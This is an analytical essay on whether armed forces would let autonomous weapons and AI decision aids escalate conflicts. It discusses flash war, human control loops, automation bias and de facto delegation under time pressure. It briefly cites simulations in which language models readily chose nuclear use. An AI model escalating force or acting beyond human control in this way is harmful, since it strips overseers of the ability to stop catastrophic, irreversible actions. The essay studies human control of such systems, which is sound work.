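# Will armed forces let unpredictable machines decide to escalate?

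## Who decides to escalate, and what giving that decision to a machine would mean

To escalate is to widen or intensify a conflict, for example by striking a new kind of target, using a heavier weapon, opening a second front or, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. Escalation authority is the recognised power to take such a step, and armed forces reserve the larger steps for particular people. They now also use software that finds targets and proposes how to attack them, and they own some weapons that can pick a target and fire without further human action. Officers and analysts disagree about whether any government would let such machines decide to escalate, when even their users cannot always predict what they will do.

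Much of the dispute concerns "flash war", a conflict that starts or grows through exchanges between machines too fast for people to intervene. Skeptics hold that commanders, nuclear doctrine, civilian control and the military's demand for reliable equipment keep humans in charge of the decision. Their critics reply that control can pass to machines without anyone handing it over, through short deadlines, automated sensors and weapons rushed into service. A smaller group thinks that some automation would strengthen deterrence. The parties often misunderstand one another because "decide", "control" and "unpredictable" each have several meanings. An ordinary naval clash can help distinguish them.

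### An incident at sea

Suppose an American destroyer is passing through a strait that a coastal state claims. A small aircraft that does not answer radio calls turns toward the ship, drops low and accelerates, and the ship's defences shoot it down. Minutes later, a missile battery on the coast fires at the destroyer. The officer who commands all US forces in the region considers striking the battery's base. The president considers a wider attack on the coastal state's ports and air force.

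Militaries assign decisions to escalate through rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how units may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for US military lawyers, lists controlling the transition from peacetime to combat as one of their purposes. The rules also convey national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach their superiors, so they have to settle some questions in advance.

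The captain may decide to fire before the aircraft does. Under the US Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with deletions, a unit commander always keeps the "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and people at any level may judge what is imminent from the facts they know at the time. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The captain should warn the aircraft if time allows. No checklist proves hostile intent, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide for use by any nation, gives examples such as adopting an attack profile or closing within weapon range.

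US Navy F-14 pilots fired under rules like these on 19 August 1981, when they shot down two Libyan Su-22s that had fired at them. The exchange ended there. Critics of the Navy's clashes with Libya feared that Washington had loosened its standard for opening fire and that this could lead to general war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy was following peacetime rules on hostile intent and self-defence that had been in place for some time, not a new standard.

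The officer in charge of the coastal battery has a similar right. He may believe that the aircraft was harmless and that the destroyer attacked it. Cole and colleagues note that some countries treat unit self-defence as a duty as well as a right, and that some let higher authority limit it. Once the battery fires, the destroyer may fire back for as long as the attack continues. Its reply may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but not what the defence requires. So two officers can exchange lethal fire without calling their capitals, while each stays within his orders. Predelegation is authority given to lower commanders in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. The term is mostly used in discussions of nuclear weapons, but unit self-defence works in much the same way.

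Self-defence arguably allows the ship to strike a launcher that is still firing from the base ashore, but striking the base's runway an hour later is much harder to justify on those grounds. Under the US rules, the secretary of defense must approve certain measures, and regional commanders send him their requests through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the proper authority has declared the coastal state's forces hostile, US units may attack them without waiting for a hostile act. The Department of Defense blanked out the passage on who may make that declaration, so the public text does not show how far the regional commander could go alone.

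Rules also differ in how much a commander may do without explicit permission. Under the American rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted. Cole and colleagues take the opposite approach, in which a commander has no authority beyond self-defence when the rules don't cover an action. The first question on their targeting checklist is whether the attacker has authority under the rules or orders, and if the answer is no, the attack cannot go ahead. They also include "retained" rules, which a unit can use only after a named commander has approved.

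The last decision belongs to the head of government. Cole and colleagues say the choice to invoke national self-defence is made at the highest levels of the state. Under the American rules, only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise the defence of foreign forces, so the destroyer's crew would need that authorisation to defend an ally's frigate sailing alongside.

Lawyers dispute where the captain's right of self-defence comes from. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that states may defend themselves against armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, while an individual's right of self-defence derives from the right to life. Corn argues in *Should the Best Offenses Ever Be a Good Defense* that the American rules wrongly apply the law for states to units and individuals. A machine seems to hold no such right on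 either view, because it is not a state and has no right to life. When a gun fires automatically, the authority to fire belongs to the captain or someone above him.

### The flash crash and the flash war

The incident becomes a flash war if software on both sides takes these steps, or drives them so fast that officers learn of each one afterwards. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton describe how systems built to win an engagement could react to one another, each reaction sensible by itself, until a skirmish grows into a war that nobody chose. Their model is the US stock market on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about Greece, a Kansas investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market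 Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Aggressive selling followed, and the index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Brown and his co-authors call high-frequency trading algorithms the primary drivers, which goes further than press accounts of the regulators' report, which put the large sell order first. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, and regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that stop trading in a share for five minutes after a 10% move. But nobody can cancel a missile strike, and, as the three authors concede, a battlefield has no central exchange that could halt both sides. Skeptics doubt that armed forces would connect machines to the decision to strike as traders connected programs to the decision to sell. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that war at machine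 speed is ten years away and always will be.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe control by a person's place in a "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack a target until a person authorises it, as when an officer on the destroyer must press a key to make the gun fire. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, so the officer would press a key only to prevent the gun from firing. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody is placed to intervene, as when the crew has switched the gun on and turned to other work.

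An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. These are working labels that states have not agreed on as legal classes (Outlook India, 2026).

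A weapon's design does not determine its label either. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the operator makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. A change of orders could move the same drone from one category to the other.

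Other cases fit none of the labels. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone strike killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Outlook India, found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board had then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed this. If the investigation is right, one can argue that either the operators' choice of the station or the software's choice of target was the decision that counts.

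Terms like "human in the loop" have a more basic limit when applied to escalation, because they describe who picks a target, while the regional commander and the president are choosing what kind of war to fight. A human could approve every target on a list and still have no say in whether the campaign should have expanded to those targets.

### Delegation on paper and in practice

Formal delegation is an explicit grant of authority to a subordinate or a machine. For example, if the fleet's orders allow the destroyer's defences to fire automatically at anything that comes within a set range and exceeds a set speed, an officer has signed those orders and an investigator can find them afterwards.

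In de facto delegation, a human formally keeps the authority to decide, but a lack of time or information, or simply habit, lets the machine's output determine the decision. Suppose that software on the regional commander's staff forecasts another salvo from the coast in four minutes and ranks a strike on the base as the best response. The commander has the secretary's approval to strike and is free to refuse. But checking the forecast would take longer than four minutes, and the software has been right all week, so he approves the strike.

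Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, imagine a system reporting that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of NATO territory between Belarus and Kaliningrad. With minutes to respond, they argue, commanders could not verify the report or consult their plans, and might depend entirely on the machine. The hypothetical makes such dependence plausible but doesn't show how often real commanders would behave that way.

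The rules on self-defence could also let a machine in effect decide to escalate. A captain judges whether an attack is imminent from the facts known at the time, and a captain with twenty seconds to decide knows mainly what the ship's software displays. If the software labels an aircraft as an attacker, the legal test for firing may be nearly met before anyone on board has judged the aircraft's purpose.

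In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, and it allows that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a future shift. Expecting that shift does not by itself authorize it, and the revised text keeps commanders responsible for what they strike.

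### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a machine unpredictable may mean that it fails at random. A worn part in the destroyer's radar might produce a phantom aircraft once in several thousand hours, at a time nobody could predict. Engineers can still estimate the failure rate by running the radar for long enough, and a navy can decide whether to accept it.

A machine can be completely consistent and still surprise users who do not understand how its rule will play out. The selling program of 2010 did this without any malfunction. It sold at a rate of 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and they were soon trading the contracts rapidly back and forth. That raised the volume without bringing in many new buyers, and the program responded by placing more sell orders, as CNNMoney (2010)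 describes. Software on the destroyer that labels every low, accelerating aircraft as an attacker would be unpredictable in the same way to a captain who sees the label but does not know the rule.

A machine may also behave differently when conditions change or an adversary interferes. A target classifier with an excellent record over open ocean may do badly in a strait full of fishing boats, and worse once the coastal state has learned which decoys fool it. Just Security lists unanticipated interactions with the environment and adversarial hacking among the weaknesses of autonomous systems. Test records are a poor guide to such failures because the enemy helps to choose the conditions the machine will face.

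The categories overlap in practice, since the selling program might have passed unnoticed on a calmer day. But it still matters which one a speaker means, because trials catch some problems better than others. An armed force that insists on reliable equipment has a fair chance of catching random failures in trials. It has a poorer chance of catching a rule that its officers misread, or a weakness that an opponent has yet to find. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, has a broader concern. Even if a weapon works as designed, someone who activates it with a general target profile may not know which object it will hit or when.

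### A weak claim and a strong one

Skeptics of flash war make two claims that are easy to confuse. They say that no state will formally give a machine authority to escalate and, more strongly, that humans will keep an effective choice about whether to escalate.

The weak claim could be true and the strong one false, as with the regional commander who has four minutes, full authority and little real choice. The reverse can also happen. Suppose orders let the destroyer's guns fire automatically at a slow boat that is still twenty minutes away, and an officer can stop the guns at any moment. A machine then has formal authority to fire, but a human still has an effective choice.

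Pledges and written rules bear mostly on the weak claim, and for nuclear weapons they support it well. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have all affirmed human control over nuclear use, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Leaders have their own reasons to mean it, since they need these weapons to work whenever properly ordered and never to go off without a proper order. But the states have not agreed on definitions, and their wording varies. China's white paper of November 2025 assigns humans "ultimate responsibility", a standard that the commander with four minutes would meet. The American report of May 2026 includes a promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. That is closer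 to the strong claim because it covers the information the president would act on.

Below the nuclear level, even the weak claim depends on what counts as escalation. If the destroyer's guns shoot down the aircraft automatically, the shot is self-defence under American rules, and a skeptic can say that no machine has escalated anything. But the coastal state will probably call it the first shot of the war. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't resolve this, because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without formally defining the phrase.

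Testing the strong claim requires different evidence, about how people respond to a machine's output under time pressure. For the destroyer, that evidence would include how many seconds the captain had between the warning and the shot, what he could see besides the software's label, and how often captains in his position have held their fire.

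## The case that armed forces will keep these decisions in human hands

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America who writes about military technology, sets out much of the skeptics' case in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He wrote it after alarmed press coverage of simulations in which language models readily used nuclear weapons, and he argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later. Soldiers and writers on military ethics add an argument about accountability. Put together, the case runs like this:

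1. Commanders answer for what their forces do, so they will not leave a grave decision to a machine that cannot answer for anything.
2. Political leaders do not surrender the most important decision they will ever make.
3. Nuclear planners choose most of their targets in advance, so faster targeting would gain them little.
4. Nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train a machine, and an adversary could manipulate the machine's inputs.
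5. Authoritarian rulers, who might seem freest to automate, centralise command and want the decision for themselves.

Conclusion: no government will give a machine the authority to escalate, least of all to use nuclear weapons.

Singer draws this conclusion only about nuclear weapons, and presents it only as likely. Skeptics of flash war need it to hold for the regional commander and the strike on the coastal base as well, but some of the premises don't apply to those cases.

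### Answering for the decision

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes an order he gave in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

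Skeptics think armed forces depend on someone being able to take responsibility for a decision, which no machine can do. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay lists political responsibility and accountability among the things that can't be automated. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as the latest in a line of technologies, from long-range artillery to precision missiles, that have put distance between the people who use force and the people it harms. On this account, AI speeds up the trend but does not change the moral structure of responsibility.

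If that is right, though, a commander is as responsible for an automated strike as for one he ordered himself. The captain who sets the destroyer's guns to fire automatically is responsible for whatever they hit. Accountability therefore still allows delegation, but it gives people a reason to be careful, because anyone who expects blame for a machine's mistakes will be slow to rely on it.

The same fear of blame could make an officer more dependent on the machine. If he ignores a warning that turns out to be true, people will ask why he thought he knew better, so he may find it safer to go along with the software. It therefore matters a lot where in the process people are supposed to use their judgment. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do once an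 autonomous weapon is active.

### Leaders who want the decision for themselves

Singer argues that politicians are too vain to let a machine make such decisions. People who reach high office trust their own judgment, and he cannot imagine one of them letting a machine pick a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear launch. He also argues that voters would soon remove a leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war, since only 3% of Americans, he reports, think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". He cites US law and the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as well, but gives them less weight because governments can change or ignore such commitments.

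This plausibly explains why no leader would hand the decision to a machine. Singer also says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That may be true of leaders who have formed a judgment, but the regional commander with four minutes has no independent view of the coming salvo to compare with the forecast. A president who hears that missiles are in the air is in much the same position, since his information about the attack comes from sensors and the software that interprets them.

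Singer thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to give up control of these decisions. China's command rules, for example, allow only one man to order a nuclear launch, and its leaders want AI to help them direct operations from Beijing. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the same desire for central control might lead autocracies to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces than democracies would. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and worry that an officer who secretly opposes the regime might disobey a launch order. Algorithms would reduce the number of people needed to carry out such an order.

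Both men could be right. A ruler could keep the launch decision to himself and have machines replace the officers who check the warning and carry out the order. The machines would have no authority to escalate, as Singer predicts, but fewer people would be left to catch their mistakes.

### Targets that stay where they are

Militaries buy AI for jobs that are too fast or too large for people to handle. Singer reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Iranian crews tried to launch hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, and each side then had to work out whether it had hit anything and whether to strike again. One military analysis called this a "90-second war" that went on for months.

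If the main benefit of AI is finding and striking targets faster, nuclear forces have little reason to adopt it. Planners assign nuclear weapons to large targets, usually chosen long before a crisis, and nobody expects to fire them in rapid cycles over weeks. Missile silos, for example, don't move, so forces don't have to keep locating them.

That seems partly right, but some nuclear targets move. Mobile missile launchers and submarines are hard to destroy because an attacker has to find them first, and AI might help with the search. Speed also matters for warning. Singer himself says that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to under ten minutes. Horowitz thinks AI could help here, because an algorithm that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders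 more time to think.

The premise does not support the skeptics' position on conventional war. The Iranian campaign shows how useful machine speed can be below the nuclear level, and the regional commander's staff would want targeting software for the same reasons US forces used it there.

### Nothing to learn from, and an enemy who lies

An image classifier can learn from millions of labelled pictures, but nobody has a comparable record of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones. Even if the algorithm outperformed people in the simulations, it would have to cope with false data from an opponent, and Singer notes that engineers have found this kind of robustness very hard to achieve. He adds that data from real conventional wars may not help much either, because US military data from Iraq and Afghanistan is a poor guide to a war against a different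 enemy.

Horowitz sees a difference between unreliable algorithms and the computer networks that armed forces already depend on despite knowing hackers can enter them. Such a network works well until someone attacks it, he argues, whereas an algorithm with too little training data may fail without an attack. He believes militaries increasingly understand this, and says the difficulty of validating systems that contain AI is a key obstacle to their adoption in the American armed forces.

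Another objection is that people lack the experience too. No serving president has fought a nuclear war, and Keay complains that nuclear theory rests on a few crises, some models and a limited number of war games. He proposes that AI systems explore many possible paths of escalation while people still make the decision. A leader briefed this way would keep full authority, but the machine would have helped determine which options he considered and which looked dangerous.

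### What the Chinese military has asked for

Most of this is reasoning about incentives, but Singer also cites evidence about what a military wants to buy. He reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, found none for projects using AI for nuclear decisions.

The figure comes from *China's Military AI Wish List*, a brief by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 but report no finding about nuclear decisions. They did not count requests by military task, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks, and they reviewed only part of the collection by hand, looking for uses in command, intelligence, targeting and related work. The "none" appears to be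 Singer's own reading of the brief.

Even if the count is correct, it's weak evidence. The collection contains no classified documents, and Probasco and her colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in it. Many of the jobs were small, and the PLA advertised them largely to companies it hadn't worked with before. A military planning to automate nuclear command would be unlikely to look for a contractor that way, so the collection would probably look the same whatever China intended.

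The software that the PLA did request is more relevant to the question of effective control. It asked for software to predict the course of political events from news and social media, and for systems to help commanders allocate forces and set military objectives. At least one request was for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". The PLA hopes such tools will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. A commander may find it difficult to overrule software that his superiors bought because they doubted his judgment. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on these systems could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

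### When a state can afford to be cautious

Horowitz makes a narrower argument than Singer's, which I think makes it better to test. He says militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. They want their weapons to work, they like full control over anything that can cause mass destruction, and their leaders do not want to limit their own options in a crisis. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand, then head of its Global Strike Command, said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

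This kind of caution has drawbacks. Horowitz gives the example of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept using muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. This probably hurt the army's performance. Conservatism therefore shows only that generals often need a strong reason to adopt new technology, not that they judge it well.

For nuclear forces, the strongest reason to automate would be fear of losing them in a first strike. A second-strike force is one that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as submarines hidden at sea. A government that trusts its submarines to survive has time to check a warning before responding. Automated warning would save it a few minutes it does not need, at the risk of a catastrophic error. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has more to gain from speed and might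 accept that risk. Horowitz therefore predicts that, other things being equal, the more a state trusts its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

Horowitz thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has taken an interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted. These cases are consistent with the argument but do not test it, and Horowitz says it is too early to make strong empirical claims.

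The condition may also change, because better sensors and algorithms could make submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, which would reduce the confidence that keeps their owners cautious. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. A mobile launcher can move in the time it takes to pass on its location and strike it, and watching the oceans closely enough would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. He would think the danger greater if those technologies improved faster than most experts expect.

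He also thinks that attitudes to a technology change over its life. Early on, people may believe a system works better than it does. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come closer to its real performance. In his view, the worst combination is when people are enthusiastic enough to put an algorithm into service before anyone has solved its safety problems. General conservatism doesn't guarantee that an armed force will avoid this, since it can be slow to buy a system and then trust it too much once it arrives.

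### Cheap predictions and costly judgment

Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech use economics to argue, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), that AI makes people more important in war. When a technology makes one thing cheap, the things people use alongside it become more valuable. Cars replaced horse-carts, for example, and created work for people who could build roads and repair engines.

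A summary from Georgia Tech divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which machine learning has made much easier. Judgment means deciding what matters and what to do about a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of the argument in The National Interest, uses rain as an example. An AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

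The same division of labour applies to the destroyer's captain. Suppose the software puts the probability that the aircraft is attacking at *p*. Let *L* be the harm if the captain holds fire against a real attacker, and *W* the harm if he shoots down an innocent aircraft. Ignoring everything else, he should fire if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If he thinks shooting down an innocent aircraft would be four times as bad as holding fire against a real attacker, the threshold is 80%. If he thinks the two are equally bad, it's 50%. So if the software's prediction is 70%, he should wait in the first case and fire in the second. The software can supply *p*, but it can't work out from radar data how much a government should care about a dead pilot or a war with the coastal state.

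This illustration also shows a weakness in how skeptics use the argument. Somebody has to choose the threshold, but they could do so months earlier and write it into the software. The destroyer's guns would then fire according to a human judgment, without anyone judging the particular case. To rule this out, skeptics have to show that a judgment made in advance is inadequate.

Goldfarb and Lindsay give reasons to think AI often won't work well for decisions about escalation. Companies such as Amazon and FedEx use AI successfully because they have good data, clear aims and a business environment with common standards. War is more violent and less predictable, and political leaders disagree about what they want from it. A threshold for escalating that made sense during a routine patrol may be badly wrong once the governments involved have begun secret talks. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that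 strategy and leadership remain work for people.

They also expect militaries that rely on AI to become more complicated, and enemies to attack the quality of their data and the coherence of their judgment. They expect this to cause more delay and confusion, not the speed that enthusiasts predict. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), describes human judgment in its full title as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. Delay would make a war at machine speed less likely, but confusion is itself a familiar cause of war. Junior personnel would do more of the work of keeping AI systems in line with military aims. People would therefore stay involved, but junior specialists would make some of the important judgments while adjusting a system, well before any general or president considers a strike.

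Ramos draws a similar distinction from experience, writing that AI "computes; it does not judge." A soldier who sees a child crouching by a road considers whether the child is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and uses context that a machine comparing patterns does not understand. But Ramos limits his argument to close combat on the ground. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter, which leaves much naval and air warfare outside his case. His own story also complicates his argument, because every source of information agreed and an experienced leader used his judgment, yet the leader was wrong. The episode supports having someone responsible for the decision more than it supports expecting people to choose correctly. Ramos says that a system able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome.

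### Which premises reach the stronger claim

The premises about political leaders support the weak claim, that no state will formally give a machine authority to escalate. They explain why a president or dictator would refuse to sign such an order, but not how much choice he would have left after several minutes with a single picture of the attack. Planned nuclear targets also support only the weak claim, because they remove one motive for automation without reducing the demand for faster warning. So, mainly, does accountability, since a commander can be fully answerable for a decision he had no real chance to examine. Singer's reading of the Chinese requests, even if correct, would show only that nobody had asked to hand over nuclear decisions.

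The problems with training data and false inputs could support the strong claim, that people will keep an effective choice, but only if officers act on them during a crisis. An officer who knows that an enemy may be deceiving the software has good reason to doubt its output, but he also needs another source of information and enough time to consult it. The argument from judgment likewise supports the strong claim only if people have to weigh the stakes during the crisis, rather than setting a threshold in the software beforehand.

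Horowitz's argument about second-strike forces comes closest, because it addresses the deadline. A leader whose weapons will survive an attack does not have to decide before it lands, so he can wait for better evidence than the machine's. This applies only to nuclear forces, and only in states that trust theirs to survive. The regional commander has no such assurance, because the next salvo from the coast may sink his ships even if America's submarines are safe.

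Singer leaves open the possibility that humans will not always have an effective choice. In the same essay, he warns that weapons that shorten the time for a decision make a "Flash War" more likely, because leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. He notes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and had time to discard them.

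## The case that control can be lost without being given away

Critics of the skeptics can accept nearly all the evidence of official reluctance. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, and the critics need not dispute this. They argue that refusing to hand over authority protects only formal authority, which an officer can keep and still have nothing left to decide.

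*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence crews, offers a standard for when an operator has something to decide. He must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around him, and be able to question the machine's output. He should also be able to call off the attack. The destroyer's captain could have a working abort button and fail every other part of this test. Critics think he could end up in that position because the deadline is too short, because software has chosen what he sees, or because of a long series of small permissions that nobody took back.

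### The shrinking deadline

Suppose the ship's radar picks up the aircraft sixty seconds before it could hit the ship. The software needs ten seconds to classify it, and the ship's missile needs thirty to launch and reach it. That leaves the captain twenty seconds, which is too few to call the pilot on the emergency frequency and wait for a reply, because that takes forty-five. In general, if *T* is the total time, *m* the time the software takes and *f* the time needed to fire, the captain can make a check that takes *c* seconds only if *c* is no greater than *T* − *m* − *f*.

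Without the check, his only contribution to the decision is his threshold for firing, which he compares with the software's probability. If the threshold is 80%, as in the earlier example, and the software gives 85%, he fires. A reply from a lost private pilot might have cut the probability to 10%, but there was no time to get one.

He can still refuse, and refusing takes no longer than approving. But he has no particular reason to refuse this recommendation rather than the next one, and his crew may die if refusing is a mistake, so approving becomes the only choice he could defend afterwards.

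Faster software ought to help, because it reduces *m*. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, agrees with Horowitz that AI in early warning systems could give leaders more time. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that such tools may appear to give commanders more time, but thinks they also speed up the war. Both could happen in the strait. If new software saves the destroyer eight seconds and the coastal state's new drone arrives fifteen seconds sooner, the captain has thirteen seconds instead of twenty.

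The political scientists Bode and Watts tried to find out how little time real operators have. They used manufacturers' marketing, government documents, think-tank reports and the press to catalogue 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have used. Several of the short-range systems that protect ships and bases reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The Russian S-400, a longer-range system, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. At such speeds, they argue, a rule that a human must approve each attack can in practice become a brief chance to veto it.

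Bode and Watts did not watch crews at work, and they describe their entries as indicative because sellers may exaggerate what a system can do. Six seconds is the machine's reaction time, and the operator sometimes has much longer to think. For example, a crew may have followed an aircraft for ten minutes before switching to automatic.

Bode and Watts also examined five cases in which air defences shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. In one, an Iranian crew near Tehran fired on a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. The crew was on the highest alert and had heard repeated warnings of cruise missiles. Its short-range radar gave it about ten seconds to interpret what it saw, and its request to superiors for authorisation did not get through. It is unclear which mode the crew was using. Bode and Watts think Iran's account points to manual control, since an airliner flies so differently from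 a cruise missile that the software would probably not have confused them. If so, time pressure can lead people to a wrong decision even when no machine recommends firing, which supports the critics' worry about time but not their worry about deference to machines.

Skeptics can reply that the captain's deadline doesn't bind the people above him. A missile in flight has to be shot down immediately, but bombing the base ashore can wait. The regional commander can move his ships out of range, rely on their defences against the next salvo and wait until morning. This reply is good for much of the incident, but it is weaker if the launchers will drive away in four minutes, because waiting would lose the chance to stop the salvo. It is weaker still for a president whose country plans to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The argument's strength therefore depends on which steps in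 a conflict have real deadlines, and many of the larger ones may not.

### The picture on the screen

More time would not help the regional commander if everything he could look at came from the same software. A ship's sensors collect far more than anyone can examine, so programs have to discard most of it. They combine radar returns into tracks, drop the ones they classify as birds or waves, label the rest and list the most dangerous first. Planning software filters and ranks possible responses in a similar way. The programs have therefore already selected the tracks and responses the officer will consider before he starts to judge them.

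In the strait, the captain sees a track labeled "attacker". He doesn't see that the same aircraft flies low over the water every week to count fishing boats, because nobody entered that into the system. He shoots it down, and the ship reports that it has destroyed a hostile aircraft. Software at regional headquarters combines this report with the battery's fire, and the sequence resembles the start of a planned attack. The software forecasts another salvo and lists three strikes of different sizes. It doesn't list a phone call to the coastal navy, because its designers built it to plan strikes. The president then hears that the coastal state has attacked an American ship twice. Three people have used their judgment by then, but the error in the label the captain saw has reached the other two as if it were independent evidence.

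Bode and Huelss (2021) make the general argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, a conceptual chapter that draws on published cases. They hold that people find it increasingly hard to doubt a targeting system when they have no other information to contest it with, and that a veto does little to fix this. They point out that the American Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 was in the loop but lacked the information to doubt its system competently.

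Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that, because of this bias, putting a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. Johnson suggests that people may defer to the machine because they take its output for hard science, believe the algorithm works at a speed and complexity beyond them, or fear it will outsmart them.

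Automation bias and the filtering of information are separate problems, though critics often conflate them. Filtering keeps contrary evidence from the captain, while automation bias leads him to discount evidence he already has. Training might teach him to take a frightened pilot's radio call seriously despite the label on the screen, but it can't help him weigh a call that never reached him. People also don't always defer to machines. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from its own system before shooting down an Iranian airliner. The strength of automation bias therefore has to be measured in each setting, and its existence alone doesn't show that commanders have lost control.

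Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders may defer more readily to a system that advises them on whether to start a war if they mistake its fluent output for careful reasoning. Humans still make the final decision with such systems, so Erskine and Miller distinguish them from automated self-defence, which could in effect let a machine start a war. Skeptics draw a similar distinction between advising and deciding.

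Human staffs also filter the information that reaches a commander, but the commander can ask a colonel how he knows something, notice if he hesitates, and check with a second colonel who is willing to contradict the first. Software can be harder to question. Messmer notes that a system built on explicit rules makes consistent decisions that people can replicate, whereas it is difficult to understand how a neural network reached its answer.

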